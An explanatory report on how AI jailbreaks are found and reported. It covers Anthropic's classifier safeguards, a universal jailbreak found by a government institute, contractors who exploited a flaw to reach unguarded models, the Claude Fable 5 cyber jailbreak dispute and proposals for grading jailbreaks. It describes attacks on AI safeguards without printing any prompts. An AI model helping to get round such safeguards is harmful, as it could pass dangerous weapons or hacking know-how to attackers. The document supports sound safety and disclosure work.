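Some separate evidence suggests that universal jailbreaks were hard to find at the time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against a newer version of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. If skilled, determined testers seldom succeed, fewer jailbreaks are likely to reach public forums. But CNAS also reported that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government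 body that tests AI models, developed a stronger method of finding jailbreaks, and that in April AISI found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic's February finding may therefore be weak evidence about the months that followed.

### What the August report added

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Three detailed accounts of it, by The Next Web and two bloggers, mention neither a public universal jailbreak of the biological classifiers nor a new figure for repair times. One of the bloggers, Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. He would probably have mentioned a public universal jailbreak if Anthropic had disclosed one, but the omission is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic that it had found none.

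Mowshowitz was struck by how much better AISI seemed to be at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. AISI has had unusual help. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores and kept in touch with them daily during critical phases. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. A member of the public who fills in the form has neither advantage, so it would be surprising if the form produced many new discoveries.

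The August report also disclosed a gap that weakens the February finding. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reading of the report, argued that a gap that "also silenced its own logging" was not minor, whatever its outcome.

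Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

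The contractors had no classifiers to get past, so this was not a jailbreak. But in February Anthropic had said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful queries as a result, it would treat the period as somewhat like one in which universal jailbreaks were available, but worse. By that standard, eleven months is far more than one day in five, at least for the people with access. The comparison is loose, because the review found no clear misuse and the public never had this access. However, Anthropic conceded that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

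Anthropic had published the February report while the gap was still open, and the report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. Anthropic overlooked this gap in its own systems for almost a year, so it could also overlook a jailbreak posted on an outside forum.

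A second incident on the same platforms shows that tips from outsiders can help. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they were not supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the contractors' access had been open for several weeks. The Next Web does not say which channel the tip came through, and the tip concerned stolen access, which the form does not cover.

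### Did anyone discuss the form?

The form seems to have attracted no press coverage and no discussion among researchers or on forums. People did comment on the launch of Claude Opus 4 and its safeguards, and some discussed universal jailbreaks.

Commentators claimed at the time that FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found a simple universal jailbreak of the new model in a six-hour test. The attack reportedly drew out information about chemical weapons. The strongest ASL-3 protections then covered only biological weapons, so even if the claim was accurate, the attack did not defeat them and would have fallen outside the form's scope. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has since made a broader claim in his biography in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The biography credits FAR.AI's testers with universal jailbreaks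 in models from all frontier developers, but gives no details of a six-hour test.

Slow repairs would have contradicted Anthropic's position, but a jailbreak in the first week would not have, because Anthropic had expected jailbreaks from the start. Its February admission about repair times gives critics a better argument than the early claims did.

Mowshowitz objects to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks. In his August commentary he argued that someone trying to make a weapon might be held up by only one or a few obstacles, and that a single exchange with a model could remove one. If he is right, the form leaves out some jailbreaks that matter, because it covers only those that work across many questions. Anthropic says its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, but that it is less confident in its safeguards if short exchanges turn out to be enough.

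### The complaint that there is nowhere to report

On 3 August 2026, more than fourteen months after the form opened, Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in an article that researchers have no good way to report jailbreaks. They did not mention the form, which may be the most revealing reaction to it. Both know the subject well. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has found serious universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave's organization tests models for many of the companies that make them.

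They wrote that a researcher who is not accepted onto a bounty programme, or who refuses its non-disclosure agreement, "has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers". This is too strong for biological jailbreaks of Claude if "safely" means privately, because anyone can use the form and Anthropic's help page mentions no non-disclosure agreement. The statement is easier to defend if "safely" means with protection from the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave pointed out that safe-harbor promises may not apply to jailbreaks, and the help page makes no such promise.

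Two people who work on this problem did not treat the form as a solution to it. They may have thought it too limited to mention, or they may not have known about it, which is quite possible since Anthropic leaves the form out of its own list of reporting channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint about Anthropic was the secrecy of its biology bounty. They contrasted it with the newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked Anthropic to open a similar channel for CBRN jailbreaks. The 2025 form is already open to everybody, but it lacks explicit terms about publication and about telling other companies, which are probably what they would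 most want added.

They also asked developers to publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks and to keep reporting channels open all year for a wide range of harms. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and allow publication after a limited embargo. Cybersecurity has had such a coordinating body since 1988. A clearing house would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because a report through Anthropic's form reaches only Anthropic unless the reporter or Anthropic passes it on.

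Barton-Cooper also described reporting a universal jailbreak to another company, Elon Musk's xAI. In October 2025 he e-mailed it to safety@x.ai, the address xAI gave for problems with its models, and received only an automated response. He had included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He and Gleave suggested that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help people sue them later. They gave no evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an understaffed inbox would explain the lack of a reply equally well.

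No similar first-hand complaint about Anthropic's form seems to exist. This may mean that Anthropic answers its reports, or only that few people have used the form. Gleave described mixed experiences with AI companies in general. He said they listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

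In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak was had much larger consequences. The case involved cyberattacks, which the form doesn't cover, but it shows how hard it can be to handle an unproven claim.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 that month with restrictions on its considerable hacking abilities. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to CNAS, Anthropic also disclosed in the card that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right for most attackers, since few have AISI's skills.

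Within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and take the model offline, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using it. Anthropic responded by ending public access. CNAS described the ban as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model. Fable 5 was still unavailable when CNAS published its analysis on 26 June.

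Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected that the evidence was only verbal, but it did not rule out that the researchers had found something. The administration replied that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both could be true, because a reliable researcher can find a jailbreak that works on very few requests. Even with a credible source, Anthropic would have had difficulty reproducing the problem or knowing what to repair without the prompts and the model's answers.

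The design of Fable 5's safeguards made a jailbreak's severity harder to judge. Anthropic chose to block some legitimate security work, such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), because it could not reliably tell who was asking. Knowing that someone got past such a block is therefore not enough to tell whether they obtained real help with an attack or only help with routine security work.

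CNAS concluded that the government needed a regular process for such incidents, and made four proposals:

- CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage.
- The two agencies would take in new reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, share the results within government and decide what can safely be made public.
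- They would grade each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it survives long conversations and automated tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain it.
- The government would match its response to the grade, from requiring a repair to restricting access to verified users or, at the extreme, cutting off the public.

The second proposal addresses the weakness in the Fable 5 case most directly, because it would have required the agencies to reproduce the jailbreak before grading it. But reproduction takes time, and CNAS did not say what should happen to a model while the agencies investigate.

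The grading scheme would suit biological jailbreaks too. Anthropic thinks a novice would need guidance over weeks, so it matters a good deal whether a technique keeps working through a long conversation. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks does not score that separately. CNAS also distinguished between publishing a general description of a technique, which may take skill to apply, and publishing a prompt that others can copy and use straight away. Under this scheme, two posts about the same jailbreak could call for responses of different urgency.

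CNAS did not specify who could submit reports to the government process. Its example began with researchers at large companies whose claims reached officials. Someone who had only seen a jailbreak on a forum might still have to report it through a channel run by the company concerned.
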